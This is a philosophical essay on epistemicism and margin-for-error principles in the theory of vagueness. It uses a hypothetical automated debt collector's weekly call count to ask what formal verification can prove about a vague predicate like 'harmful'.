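# Sharp but unknowable harm thresholds: epistemicism, margins for error and verification

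## Vague harm predicates and proofs about them

A vague predicate is a word with borderline cases and no apparent exact point at which it starts to apply. The stock examples in the philosophy of language are "tall", "bald" and "heap", and "harmful" is vague too. The vagueness of "harmful" has become a problem for computer scientists who try to verify automated systems. To verify a system is to prove that it, as modelled, satisfies a formal statement of what it must or must not do. Most people want an automated system to do no harm, but such a proof needs exact conditions, and nobody has an exact condition for harm.

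Philosophers disagree about whether "harmful" has an exact cutoff, a point at which the word starts to apply. Epistemicism is the view that it does, and that vagueness is our unavoidable ignorance of where the cutoff lies. On rival theories, there is no hidden cutoff to be ignorant of. The dispute developed around words like "heap" and "bald", but it also affects what a proof of harmlessness could establish.

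A borderline case is one in which competent, fully informed speakers cannot settle whether the word applies. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* shows why the speakers must be fully informed. People looking at a boy cannot tell whether he is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index and then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each test may settle what the last one left open. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle the matter. Borderline cases remain even when the comparison class is fixed. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, considers only the male undergraduates of one university, with a table of everybody's exact height. Those over 220 cm are tall and those under 150 cm are not, but for some of the students in between, the table does not settle whether they are tall.

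### The debt collector

Suppose an automated debt collector phones a person *n* times a week. Futurism, citing reporting by Wired, described lenders' growing use of AI voice agents, including one called Eve that phoned a Seattle man about a $266 dispute with a past landlord. In our example, only *n* varies. The person, the debt and the polite script stay the same, the calls are evenly spaced through the day, and a week runs from Monday to Sunday. Zero calls do no harm and forty, nearly six a day, plainly do, but no single additional call in between seems to make the difference.

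Those are the ingredients of a sorites paradox, an argument in which many tiny steps, none of which seems to matter, lead from a clear case to a clear non-case. The name comes from the Greek for "heap". Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) lists the argument's requirements: a finite series ordered along the dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first item and false of the last. For the debt collector, the argument goes like this.

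- Premise 0: 0 calls a week are harmless.
- Premise 1: If 0 calls a week are harmless, then 1 call a week is harmless.
- Premise 2: If 1 call a week is harmless, then 2 calls a week are harmless.
- (And so on, with one premise for each added call.)
- Premise 40: If 39 calls a week are harmless, then 40 calls a week are harmless.
- Conclusion: 40 calls a week are harmless.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", and applies it forty times. The conclusion is false. The same reasoning also works in reverse. If we start from the harm that 40 calls do and take away one call at a time, we conclude that a collector who never phones anybody is doing harm.

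In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, the fault lies in the premises. Classical logic includes bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, so each number of calls from 0 to 40 is either harmless or harmful. Since 40 is harmful, there must be a smallest harmful number, *k*. Since 0 is harmless, *k* is at least 1, so *k* − 1 calls are harmless while *k* calls are harmful. Premise *k* therefore has a true "if" part and a false "then" part, which is the only combination that makes a conditional false in classical logic. If we add that extra calls never undo the harm of earlier ones, exactly one of the forty conditionals is false, but we can't tell which from this reasoning.

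The paradox arises even without the word "if". *Vagueness*, a chapter for the *Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Language*, sets it up using a series of denials. In the debt collector's case, one denial would be that it is not the case that 14 calls are harmless and 15 are not. Each denial sounds right because its opposite sounds absurd, and in classical logic each is equivalent to the matching conditional.

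From here on, we assume that 14 calls a week are harmless and 15 are harmful, though no study supports these numbers. Premise 15 is then the only false one. Premises 1 to 14 are true because both halves are true, and Premises 16 to 40 are true because their "if" parts are false. Both 14 and 15 are borderline cases, and nobody in the example, including the engineer, the debtor and any regulator, can find out that the line falls between them. Fixing a number lets us compare what is true in the example with what anyone there could know. It also grants the epistemicist's view for the sake of argument, so someone who rejects hidden cutoffs will reject the assumption too.

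Vagueness is easily confused with ambiguity, disagreement about values and missing facts, all of which also arise in the debt collector example. An ambiguous term has several meanings. "A week" could mean Monday to Sunday or any seven consecutive days, and a speaker removes the ambiguity by saying which she meant. A lender and a debt adviser may disagree about values, disputing whether distress over money that someone really owes counts as harm at all. They could settle that and still face borderline numbers of calls. In Mahtani's contrasting case, we are missing a fact, because a basketball team has an exact minimum height, perhaps 183 cm or 184 cm, that nobody has told us.

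American law combines a vague ban on harassing calls by debt collectors with an exact number of calls. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) forbids collectors to phone people "repeatedly or continuously" with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge, explains the number in *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*. A collector who places no more than seven calls about a debt within seven consecutive days, and none in the week after a conversation, is presumed to comply with the ban. A collector who places an eighth call in that period is presumed to violate it.

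Evidence can overturn either presumption. One call on a Wednesday and six more that Friday stay within the limit, but calls that close together may still rebut the presumption of compliance. A collector who makes an eighth call may be able to rebut the presumption of a violation by showing that another law required the call. The CFPB also thinks that seven unanswered calls combined with a run of unsolicited emails would likely amount to harassment, even if neither would alone. The seven-call limit is a stipulated boundary. The CFPB chose exactly where the presumption changes, and it did not have to believe that harassment begins with the eighth call.

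### What a proof needs

Verification has three parts, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, and in the strongest case it produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes with this aim under the heading of guaranteed safety by design.

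*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) gives an earlier and plainer account. In it, verification takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be checked. The output is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a possible run of the system in which the property fails.

The rule "never more than 7 calls a week" is easy to put through this process. Suppose the debt collector's program keeps a counter, *c*, and resets it to zero at the start of every Monday. Before each call, the program checks whether *c* is less than 7. If it is, the program adds one to *c* and dials; otherwise it waits until Monday. The world model has to assume that every call to this person goes through this code, that the phone network never redials by itself, and that the clock is right. The specification is that *c* never exceeds 7.

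The proof is short. The counter starts at 0, and the Monday reset returns it to 0. The only step that raises it runs only when the counter is 6 or lower, and leaves it at 7 or lower. So the counter never exceeds 7. If the programmer had typed "less than or equal to 7" in the test, the verifier would reject the program and output a week with eight calls as a counterexample.

This proof has the same form as the sorites, since it also proceeds one call at a time. It is sound because one more call can break the condition "at most 7" at a known point, between 7 and 8, and the programmer put the test exactly there.

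The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. The program could place seven calls on a Sunday and seven more on the Monday without violating that specification. An engineer who meant the limit to apply to any seven consecutive days, as in the American rule, has verified the wrong specification. The mistake comes from the ambiguity of "week", and rewriting the specification fixes it.

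To check "never a harmful number of calls", the verifier needs a value, harmful or not, for every number of calls that the program might reach. The engineer can confidently fill in the values for 0, 1, 2 and 40, but not for some of the numbers in between. If the program can reach one of those, the verifier can't give a yes or no answer. Seshia and colleagues define a formal specification as a precise, mathematical statement of what the system should do, and "never a harmful number of calls" is not yet precise enough to be one. The engineer could leave "harmful" as an undefined symbol and add the assumption that seven calls or fewer are never harmful. The verifier would then accept the same program as before, but she chose the exact number in the assumption, and the proof doesn't justify her choice.

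She could also define "harmful" as "more than seven calls a week", but a comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests why that wouldn't answer the question. Someone who defines "child" as anyone under eighteen is adapting the word to suit a purpose. That may be sensible, but it doesn't show on which day a person stops being a child.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that harm is hard to specify. They ask how to formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, and their answer is mostly about missing facts. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on the world in complicated ways, they say, so the world model would have to be very detailed. They add that the requirement needs a formal definition of harm, and that theoretical proposals for one exist. But a more detailed world model would not help with vagueness. Even if a perfect model could predict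 every interrupted meal and bad night's sleep that 12 calls a week would cause, the engineer would still have no yes-or-no answer to whether they amount to harm.

In practice engineers tend to verify a precise substitute for the vague predicate. Seshia and colleagues openly recommend this. Nobody knows how to write an exact specification for a component that tells humans from other objects, so they would instead specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object while moving. A cap on weekly calls is the same kind of substitute. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing specifications from 0 to 7, and the cap would sit at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. At level 4 the specification is still a logical formula, but trained neural networks supply the meaning of some of its human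 concepts. A debt collector built that way might have to stop calling whenever a learned classifier scores the week above some threshold for "harmful". That condition is exact, and a verifier can take it as input.

The engineer can get a proof in several ways, but each leaves a question open. If she proves that the program never places more than 14 calls a week, then by assumption it never places a harmful number, but nobody can know that 14 is low enough, so it is unclear what the proof has established. She could instead verify a stricter limit of 7, well within the range that people think harmless. But does her ignorance of the cutoff justify the stricter limit, and why choose 7 rather than 5 or 10? If a classifier trained on people's judgments labels 12 calls a week harmful and 11 harmless, did that boundary exist before the training, or did the training create it?

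## The epistemicist case that "harmful" has an exact cutoff

In the debt collector example, an epistemicist believes that one particular extra call turns a harmless week into a harmful one. Most people find this hard to believe. Timothy Williamson, whose *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defence of the view, likewise holds that removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into a non-heap. Roy Sorensen defends a similar view in *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001), on different grounds.

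Wright (1995) says in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists have to explain both why we should believe in the cutoffs and why nobody can find them. Williamson explains the ignorance by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error, but this explanation only matters if there is a cutoff.

Wright opposes the view but concedes that it solves the sorites without changing logic. He also credits it with drawing attention to the fact that nobody observes indeterminacy. We only observe people hesitating over 14 calls, disagreeing, or feeling that any firm answer would be wrong. They might do so because there is no fact of the matter, or because there is a fact that we can't get at. Williamson chooses the second explanation largely to keep classical logic, which he thinks is simpler and more powerful than its rivals, with a better record and a better fit with other theories.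 He would keep it even if he could find no mistake in a philosophical objection to hidden cutoffs.

### The argument from "true" and "false"

Williamson also argues that anyone who denies bivalence for a meaningful statement contradicts herself. In *Williamson on Epistemicism*, Dorr (2005) states the argument's two principles roughly like this.

- (T) If an utterance says that P, it is true if and only if P.
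- (F) If an utterance says that P, it is false if and only if not P.

Suppose a debt adviser says, "14 calls a week are harmful." This is a borderline case, so an opponent of epistemicism might say that her statement is neither true nor false. The argument goes as follows.

1. Her statement is not true, and it is not false.
2. By (T), her statement is true if and only if 14 calls are harmful. It is not true, so 14 calls are not harmful.
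3. By (F), her statement is false if and only if 14 calls are not harmful. It is not false, so it is not the case that 14 calls are not harmful.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

Step 1 is inconsistent with the two principles. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, point out that the contradiction arises even in intuitionistic logic, a weaker system in which refuting "not A" doesn't establish A. An intuitionist can therefore reject the denial of bivalence without asserting bivalence. In classical logic, refuting the denial does establish bivalence, so there is a smallest harmful number.

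One way out is to say that the adviser hasn't said anything. Marques (2003) describes the argument as leaving two options: either a problematic utterance says nothing, or it can't be neither true nor false. "This dagger is sharp" plausibly says nothing if there is no dagger. But Williamson replies that almost all our utterances contain a vague word, so on this view we would hardly ever say anything. A debtor who complains that 40 calls a week are harmful is surely saying something.

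Most opponents reject (T) instead. Pelletier and Stainton consider a logic with a third value, "indeterminate". If "14 calls are harmful" is indeterminate, then the claim that this sentence is true is false rather than indeterminate, so the two sides of (T) don't match. They accept that if the sentence is true, 14 calls are harmful. But they reject the reverse, that if 14 calls are harmful, the sentence is true, and step 2 depends on it.

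Williamson answers by asking what else, besides 14 calls being harmful, the adviser's statement that they are harmful could need in order to be true. Pelletier and Stainton reply that some sentences do need more. "John isn't strong enough" isn't true or false until we know what he isn't strong enough for, and vague sentences might likewise depend on the speaker's purposes and what she is comparing things with.

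That position is coherent, but it doesn't help much with the debt collector. The person, the debt and the script are all fixed, and (T) is about what a speaker says on a particular occasion, when she may already have made her purposes clear. If she has, and 14 calls are still a borderline case, she faces Williamson's question again. Pelletier and Stainton argue more convincingly that the question only seems unanswerable to someone who already thinks that everything either has a property or lacks it, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

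Wright would reject step 1. He thinks a borderline case is one left open, so that two competent people may disagree about it without either making a mistake. Someone who holds this view doesn't say that the adviser's statement is neither true nor false, so the contradiction doesn't arise. Williamson's argument therefore isn't decisive, but it does require opponents either to give up (T) or to explain how a question can be open without anyone's answer to it being untrue.

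Williamson's other argument imagines a panel of omniscient, cooperative speakers who are told to say "yes" if and only if a given number of calls is harmful. If they all follow the instruction, either all say "yes" or none do. When they are asked about each number from 0 to 40, the whole panel must therefore switch its answer at some number. Dorr objects that if 14 is a borderline case, it is also unclear whether someone who says "yes" to 14 has followed the instruction. We therefore have no reason to expect the panel to agree.

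### Sorensen's route

Sorensen argues from how sensitive vague words are to small changes. "Harmful" is obviously sensitive to a difference of 40 calls, since 0 calls are harmless and 40 are not. So a sorites argument that goes up by 40 calls at a time has a false premise. It also seems that if steps of a given size produce a false premise, steps one call smaller will too. Applying this 39 times shows that the sorites that goes up one call at a time has a false premise, just as epistemicists say. To block this conclusion, an opponent has to believe that "harmful" stops being sensitive below some exact step size, say 6 calls, which would be another hidden cutoff.

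Wright replies that, instead of saying that one call never matters, opponents of the cutoff can say that a definitely harmless number of calls is never immediately followed by a definitely harmful one. If 14 calls are definitely harmless, it then follows only that 15 are not definitely harmful, and the sorites stops there. An epistemicist will ask what "definitely" adds to "harmless". Wright tentatively suggests that something is definitely so when anyone who judged otherwise must have gone wrong in some way, for instance by misunderstanding the word.

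Another of Sorensen's arguments involves two clones growing taller at the same rate, one of whom starts first. The debt collector's version has two identical debtors, Anna and Ben, who each get one more call every week than the week before. Anna's calls started a week before Ben's. If a process starts earlier and runs at the same rate, it should finish earlier, so Anna reaches a harmful number of calls before Ben does. There must then be a week in which her calls are harmful and his are not, though she gets only one more than he does. Wright thinks the principle about starting and finishing works only if the finish is at least as precise as the start. Anna's calls began in an exact week, but it is disputed whether they also became harmful in an exact week.

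Williamson thinks that the way people use "harmful" fixes its cutoff. Sorensen, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, says that nothing controls whether a borderline statement is true, and that this is why we don't know whether it is. One reason the entry gives for looking beyond use is that vague thoughts may occur in an innate language of thought that nobody uses to communicate, in which case no community's use could fix a cutoff. Sorensen therefore doesn't have to explain how debtors' and judges' use of the word set the cutoff at 15 calls, but he has to accept that "15 calls are harmful" may be true without anything making it true.

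### How use could pick a number

Williamson holds that use determines meaning only in a fairly weak sense. Two communities that used "harmful" in exactly the same way, in the same surroundings, could not mean different things by it. He offers no method for calculating meaning from use, and points out that his rivals have none either. The dependence may be "unsurveyably chaotic", so even a huge record of how people talk might not be enough to work out the cutoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to long-range weather, where a butterfly in Tokyo might set off a tornado in Kansas. Mahtani adds in *Can vagueness cut out at any order* that, on Williamson's view, an unnoticeably small shift in use could easily have given our words slightly different meanings. On this view, a few more letters of complaint might have moved the cutoff for "harmful" from 15 to 14.

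Critics think our use of words like "harmful" is too patchy to pick out one number. In *Vague so untrue*, Braun and Sider deny that the facts that determine meaning single out one property for "red" to express, even if those facts include causal connections and the naturalness of some properties as well as use. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe compares the problem to marking exams. A rule that identical scripts must get the same mark doesn't settle what the pass mark is. Similarly, the claim that words used identically have the same meaning doesn't show that our use of "harmful" picks out an exact number.

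Williamson replies that a statement is false unless something makes it true. Suppose people's use of "harmful" makes it true of 15 or more calls and false of 7 or fewer, but is evenly balanced from 8 to 14. Nothing makes "14 calls are harmful" true, so it is false, and the same goes for 8 to 13, which puts the cutoff between 14 and 15.

Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, describes this as a parasitic strategy. Epistemicists wait for their opponents to work out which statements our use of language makes true, then count every other meaningful statement as false. If the opponents can't work this out, they have no better theory of meaning than the epistemicist. The strategy doesn't let anyone calculate the cutoff, because the edges of the balanced range are vague too.

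If nothing makes either "14 calls are harmful" or "14 calls are not harmful" true, the rule seems to make both false, which classical logic forbids. Weatherson repairs the rule on Williamson's behalf by applying the default only to simple sentences and using ordinary logic for the rest. "14 calls are harmful" is then false, so its negation is true.

But the default rule doesn't specify which sentences are simple, because it doesn't settle whether "harmful" or "harmless" is the basic word. If "harmful" is basic and "harmless" means "not harmful", then 8 to 14 calls are harmless. If "harmless" is basic, those numbers are not harmless, and the line falls between 7 and 8. A debt adviser who asks whether the calls are harmful and an engineer who asks whether they are safe could get opposite defaults from the same patterns of use.

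Weatherson also has a counterexample that the repair doesn't fix. It is vague where Mount Kilimanjaro begins, so many lumps of rock with slightly different masses are equally good candidates for being the mountain. Use doesn't make any statement of the form "Kilimanjaro has mass *m*" true, so by default they are all false. But an epistemicist believes that Kilimanjaro has an exact mass, so one of them must be true. Dorr mentions a purer case of symmetry, which he credits to Robert Brandom. The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and mathematicians could swap them throughout without making any theorem false. It is hard to see what in their use makes "*i*" the name of one root rather than the other, and a preference for falsehood doesn't settle which one it names.

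Epistemicists can reply that use alone doesn't determine what a word refers to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they think some boundaries may be more eligible than others for a word to refer to, in which case the environment also helps determine the reference. That might help with Kilimanjaro, if one lump of rock stands out, but it can't help with perfect mirror images like *i* and −*i*. Fourteen calls a week might stand out slightly because it is two a day, but that is a weak reason to put the boundary there. Because "harmful" is a predicate rather than a name, the default rule can still give it a consistent cutoff once somebody settles which word is basic. But Williamson needs a general explanation of how vague words come to have exact meanings, and the rule doesn't provide one.

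### Whose use, and in which context?

Debtors, the clinicians who treat them, courts and regulators all use the word "harmful". Suppose the debtors' use alone would put the smallest harmful number at 9 calls a week, the clinicians' at 12 and the courts' at 22. If they all speak one language, all of their use helps fix a single cutoff, though nobody can say how much weight each group has. Courts might count for more because others defer to them, or for less because they use the word for a special purpose. Alternatively, the groups may mean slightly different things by the word, in which case a doctor who says 14 calls a week are harmful and a judge who says they are not could both be right.

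Williamson relies on the idea of a speech community without saying exactly who belongs to one. He admits that the term is vague, and he doesn't rule out a community of one person. The CFPB's stipulated limit of seven calls doesn't settle where the cutoff for "harmful" lies. Still, if debtors and collectors started to talk as though eight calls were too many, their talk would become part of the use that fixes it.

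Context can shift the cutoff even for one speaker. A doctor may describe 12 calls a week as harmful when she writes to the lender, but not when she decides whether they explain a patient's illness. So the word probably has many cutoffs. Epistemicists can accept this, since each context could have its own exact line, but it makes their view harder to use. Pelletier and Stainton worry that if meanings keep shifting in ways nobody can detect, then for all we know a word changes its meaning between an argument's premises and its conclusion. Epistemicists would then have saved classical logic, but we couldn't tell when we were entitled to apply it.

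### Watson's epistemicism without a single line

In *Vagueness: Two Myths*, Watson (2026) thinks epistemicists have conceded too much. Williamson and Sorensen accept that their view conflicts with the intuition that tiny differences don't matter and commits them to sharp borderlines. Watson keeps bivalence but denies both claims about epistemicism.

He argues that our intuitions about tiny differences don't concern units such as hairs or centimetres. When we imagine a man growing slightly, we imagine a little more height, and height is dense, meaning that between any two heights there is another. The usual sorites argument goes up in units, so he thinks intuition never supported its premises.

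This doesn't work for the debt collector, because there is no number of calls between 14 and 15 a week. Watson could say that the harm comes from distress, which varies smoothly, but the premises people find so plausible are about one more call, which they can easily imagine.

His second suggestion doesn't need density. "Dogs bark" is true even though some dogs don't, and "one more call doesn't make a harmless week harmful" may be true in the same way. Such generalisations allow exceptions, so nobody can use them to prove that 40 calls are harmless. Williamson could accept this too, since a single cutoff produces only one exception.

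It doesn't fully explain the puzzle, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the paradox still seems puzzling to students whose logic teacher keeps reminding them that the premise allows no exceptions. The debt collector's sorites has forty separate premises instead of a generalisation, and each sounds right by itself. Watson explains this better by comparing the sorites to a lottery, in which we can reasonably expect each ticket to lose while knowing that one will win. If someone thought the cutoff equally likely to fall at any of the forty steps, she would give each premise a 97.5% chance of being true. That explains why we accept each premise, but not why it seems that one call *couldn't* make the difference.

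Watson's case against sharp borderlines is more radical. A borderline, in his sense, is a point with only harmless numbers on one side and only harmful ones on the other. Bivalence guarantees such a point only if the series is monotonic, meaning that any number above a harmful one is also harmful. *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (Wright, 2021) builds this condition into the definition of a suitable sorites series, but Watson drops it. He imagines a wall that fades from black to white but consists entirely of tiny black and white dots. Every point is one colour or the other, but no line divides the black from the white. He argues that people use vague words erratically in borderline cases, so we should expect the truth about those cases to be erratic too.

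Suppose that in the debt collector case the harmful numbers are 11, 13, 15, 16 and everything from 18 up. Every number is then either harmful or harmless, and there is no single cutoff, but there is still a smallest harmful number, 11, and a largest harmless one, 17. Watson has replaced one sharp line with several, so four of the forty premises are false instead of one.

Switching to a dense quantity doesn't remove the sharp lines. Suppose nobody up to 150 cm is tall and some greater heights are tall. Then there is an exact height below which nobody is tall, and tall heights begin at or just above it, mixed with heights that are not tall. To avoid this, Watson would have to count a few heights as tall all the way down the scale, even among people who are clearly short. He is right that bivalence alone doesn't entail a borderline in his sense, but people who object to hidden cutoffs will probably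 also object to an exact, hidden edge to the mixed zone.

The scattered numbers are also hard to believe in this example because they imply that a twelfth call can turn a harmful week into a harmless one. Only the number of calls changes here, so the point Watson cites, that a man with fewer hairs may look less bald if they are better arranged, doesn't apply. He also cites evidence that speakers are inconsistent about borderline cases. But speakers' use of "harmful" also includes their agreement that, other things being equal, more harassing calls are not less harmful, and that agreement is much steadier than their verdicts on 11 or 12 calls.

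To explain what makes borderline statements true, Watson imagines a jury of ideally competent speakers. A statement is false if the jurors agree that it is false, and true otherwise. This reverses Williamson's default. If the jurors can't agree about any number from 8 to 14, all of those numbers count as harmful, and the smallest harmful number drops from 15 to 8. But the jurors also can't agree that "14 calls are not harmful" is false, so the rule would make that statement true as well. Watson therefore has to restrict the rule to simple sentences, as Williamson does. He expects the jury's decisions to be erratic, which would cause the scatter.

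If he is right about the scatter, a proof that the program never places more than 14 calls a week would no longer rule out a harmful number, because the program could still place 11 or 13. In this example, the engineer would need a cap of 10.

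## Margin-for-error principles and their critics

People know that 0 calls a week are harmless and that 40 are harmful. If 15 is the smallest harmful number, an epistemicist has to explain why nobody can find that out, and why the methods that work for 0 and 40 fail at 14. Wright knew of only one epistemicist, Williamson, who took this task very seriously. Williamson's explanation is that knowledge needs a margin for error, so someone who could easily have been wrong doesn't know, even if she happens to be right.

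### Judging a crowd by eye

Suppose 1,000 people are standing in a square, and a woman at a window can judge the size of a crowd to within 100. She can't know that there are exactly 1,000, because 990 would have looked the same to her, but she may well know that there are at least 900.

Williamson's ordinary margin-for-error principle generalises from such cases. Let *a* be the actual case, and let *dist*(*a*, *b*) measure how much another case *b* differs from it. If someone knows P in *a*, then P is true in every case *b* for which *dist*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *d*, where *d* is the margin for error.

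For the woman at the window, the distance is the difference in headcount and *d* is 100, so the cases that matter have between 900 and 1,100 people. "There are at least 900 people" is true in all of them. "There are at least 901 people" is false in the case with 900, so she doesn't know it, although it is true. The principle gives only a necessary condition for knowledge, since she wouldn't know that there are at least 900 people if she never looked out of the window.

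So nobody can find a sharp boundary with a method that has a margin for error. Wright illustrates this with a row of colour patches that runs smoothly from red to orange.

1. Suppose somebody knows, by looking, that patch 50 is red and patch 51 is orange.
2. She then knows that patch 50 is red, so by the margin principle patch 51 is red too.
3. But nobody can know something false, so patch 51 is orange and not red.
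4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so she doesn't know both things.

A debtor who never counted her calls could be ignorant in this way. Suppose she remembers the number to within 2 and, contrary to our assumption, somebody has told her that 15 is the smallest harmful number. If she received 16 calls, she doesn't know that she received a harmful number, because 14 is within her margin. If she received 17, she may know that she did. Her phone records would remove this kind of ignorance.

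### Counting the calls

Now suppose the engineer has the phone records, showing exactly 14 calls. She won't mistake 14 calls for 15, but she still doesn't know whether 14 calls are harmless.

The ordinary principle can't explain this. The woman at the window needed a margin because she could easily have confused one number with another, but the engineer couldn't easily make that mistake. Suppose the principle applied anyway because cases with 14 and 15 calls are similar enough. The engineer then couldn't know that 14 calls are harmless, because 15 are not. But by the same reasoning she couldn't know that the debtor received fewer than 15 calls, which she plainly knows from the records.

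Dorr points out more generally that no principle of this form can explain why we don't know a necessary truth. Once we have described the calls, the person and everything the calls do to her, nothing else seems relevant to whether they harm her. So if 14 calls with exactly those effects are harmless, they are harmless in every possible case, and the claim meets the ordinary condition however large we make *d*. Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* gives an even purer example, in which 17 is a borderline case of a "small" number. If 17 is small, it couldn't have failed to be small, and it makes no sense to worry that 17 could easily have been 18.

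### A word that could have meant something else

Williamson's solution is to keep the facts the same and vary the word's meaning. He distinguishes two ways in which "Jack is bald" might have been false. Jack might have had more hair, which would be a worldly difference. Or people might have used "bald" slightly differently, so that it expressed a slightly more demanding condition that Jack, with the same hair, didn't meet. This would be a semantic difference. Williamson thinks the semantic differences are what prevent knowledge in borderline cases.

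This leads to a metalinguistic margin-for-error principle. If someone knows something by making a judgment in certain words, those words express a truth in every sufficiently similar case where she makes that judgment. These include cases where her community uses the words slightly differently. Yli-Vakkuri (2016), in *Epistemicism and modality*, follows the philosopher John Hawthorne in calling a sentence "semantically plastic" if a very slight difference in use would have changed its meaning.

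Suppose that small differences in how people use "harmful" could have put the smallest harmful number of calls anywhere from 13 to 17. Suppose also that nobody would have noticed, so everyone would have made the same judgments. The table shows when "*n* calls are harmless" would have been true.

| *n* | Cutoff at 13 | Cutoff at 14 | Cutoff at 15 (actual) | Cutoff at 16 | Cutoff at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
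| 12 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 13 | false | true | true | true | true |
| 14 | false | false | true | true | true |
| 15 | false | false | false | true | true |
| 16 | false | false | false | false | true |
| 17 | false | false | false | false | false |

A sentence is metalinguistically safe only if it is true in all five columns. "12 calls are harmless" passes this test. "13 calls are harmless" fails because the cutoff could easily have been 13, and "14 calls are harmless" fails because it could easily have been 13 or 14. So 13 and 14 calls are harmless, but nobody can know this. Similarly, 15 and 16 calls are harmful, but nobody can know this. "17 calls are harmful" is safe.

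The metalinguistic principle also explains how epistemicists can be confident that a cutoff exists without knowing where it is. "There is a smallest harmful number" is true in every column, while "The smallest harmful number is 15" is true in only one. In the sorites, each of Premises 13 to 17 is false in exactly one column, so nobody can know any of them, even though only Premise 15 is actually false. This fits well with how people react to the argument, since they can tell that something has gone wrong but can't say at which step.

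Williamson gives a reason independent of vagueness for considering differences in what a sentence means. Suppose a student accepts a true theorem because a coin came up heads. The theorem is true in every possible case, so varying only the facts won't reveal any danger of error. He argues that a useful safety condition for mathematical knowledge must cover cases in which the sentence means something else. But he adds that the differences in meaning that matter in mathematics are typically much larger than those that matter for vagueness, and that speakers could notice them. The mathematical case therefore supports considering differences in meaning, but it doesn't show that differences too small to notice can prevent knowledge.

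### How easily the cutoff moves

The numbers 13 to 17 are an assumption, and the explanation depends on something like it. Domosławski defends semantic plasticity in his thesis, and he motivates it by noting that large changes in use produce large changes in meaning. Any large change consists of many small ones, so he finds it natural to conjecture that even a tiny change in use shifts the meaning a little.

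This is a reasonable conjecture, but it doesn't follow from the premise about large changes. Suppose 1,000 extra letters of complaint would lower the smallest harmful number of calls from 15 to 10. If the cutoff only ever moves down, and by whole calls, then between one and five of the letters lower it and the other 995 or more leave it unchanged. To know that "14 calls are harmless" is unsafe, we would have to know that our actual use of the word is close to a point where the cutoff moves.

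An epistemicist could say that each letter slightly changes the amount of distress that counts as harm. This fits the conjecture better but creates a new difficulty. If the harm threshold lies comfortably between the distress caused by 14 calls and that caused by 15, small shifts in the threshold won't change which numbers of calls are harmful, and "14 calls are harmless" will be safe after all.

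Williamson's better defence is that "sufficiently similar" covers more than one additional letter. People could have used "harmful" differently in many small ways, and some combinations of these differences would probably move the cutoff by a call or two. This is plausible because people use the word so casually, though Kerr and Scharp hold that meanings are more stable.

### Does reliability require a margin?

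The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente thinks that Williamson's justification for both kinds of principle involves an equivocation. One could arise from the idea of reliability. We expect a reliable judge not to be wrong in similar cases, and she is wrong only in cases where she believes P and P is false. The ordinary principle is stricter because it requires P to be true in all similar cases, including those in which she would no longer believe it.

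Somebody with perfect judgment of crowds would believe "there are at least 1,000 people" when there were 1,000 and stop believing it when there were 999. She would be completely reliable without any margin. Williamson can reply that a real person who believes "at least 1,000" on seeing 1,000 people would also have believed it on seeing 999. That seems right, but it makes the margin a consequence of limited eyesight rather than a requirement that all knowledge has to meet.

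Gómez-Torrente also argues that the ordinary principle has unacceptable consequences when we apply it to vague words. One derivation uses iterated knowledge (knowing that one knows, and so on). Suppose the engineer knows that if she knows that *n* calls are harmless, then *n* + 1 calls are harmless. If she knows that 0 calls are harmless, it follows that 1 call is. If she also knows that she knows that 0 calls are harmless, she can work out that 2 calls are, and forty layers of knowledge would take her to 40 calls. Williamson denies that she has all forty layers, arguing that each additional layer is available in a narrower range of cases. That blocks the derivation, but it also means that she lacks unlimited iterated knowledge even that a collector who never phones does no harm.

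### Is metalinguistic safety necessary for knowledge?

The metalinguistic principle avoids the gap between being reliable and having true neighbours, because it covers only cases in which the person makes the same judgment. But this restriction exposes it to another objection. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) assume for most of their paper that vague words have exact cutoffs. They argue that even if knowledge did require metalinguistic safety, it wouldn't follow that nobody can know the cutoffs. Gómez-Torrente similarly argues that, under assumptions an epistemicist would accept, the metalinguistic principle is compatible with epistemicism being false.

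Suppose the engineer had an instinct that followed every small change in how people use "harmful". With the cutoff at 15, she would say that 14 is the largest harmless number. If people had used the word slightly differently, so that the cutoff was 14, she would have said 13. Her judgment about 14 would then be metalinguistically safe, because she wouldn't have made it in any of the nearby cases in which it was false. The principle doesn't rule out such an instinct. Dorr has a related doubt about a version of the principle that requires a belief to come from a mechanism that couldn't easily have produced a false one. He asks whether it is plausible that we have no access to a mechanism that would judge a borderline colour correctly without making mistakes in the nearby cases.

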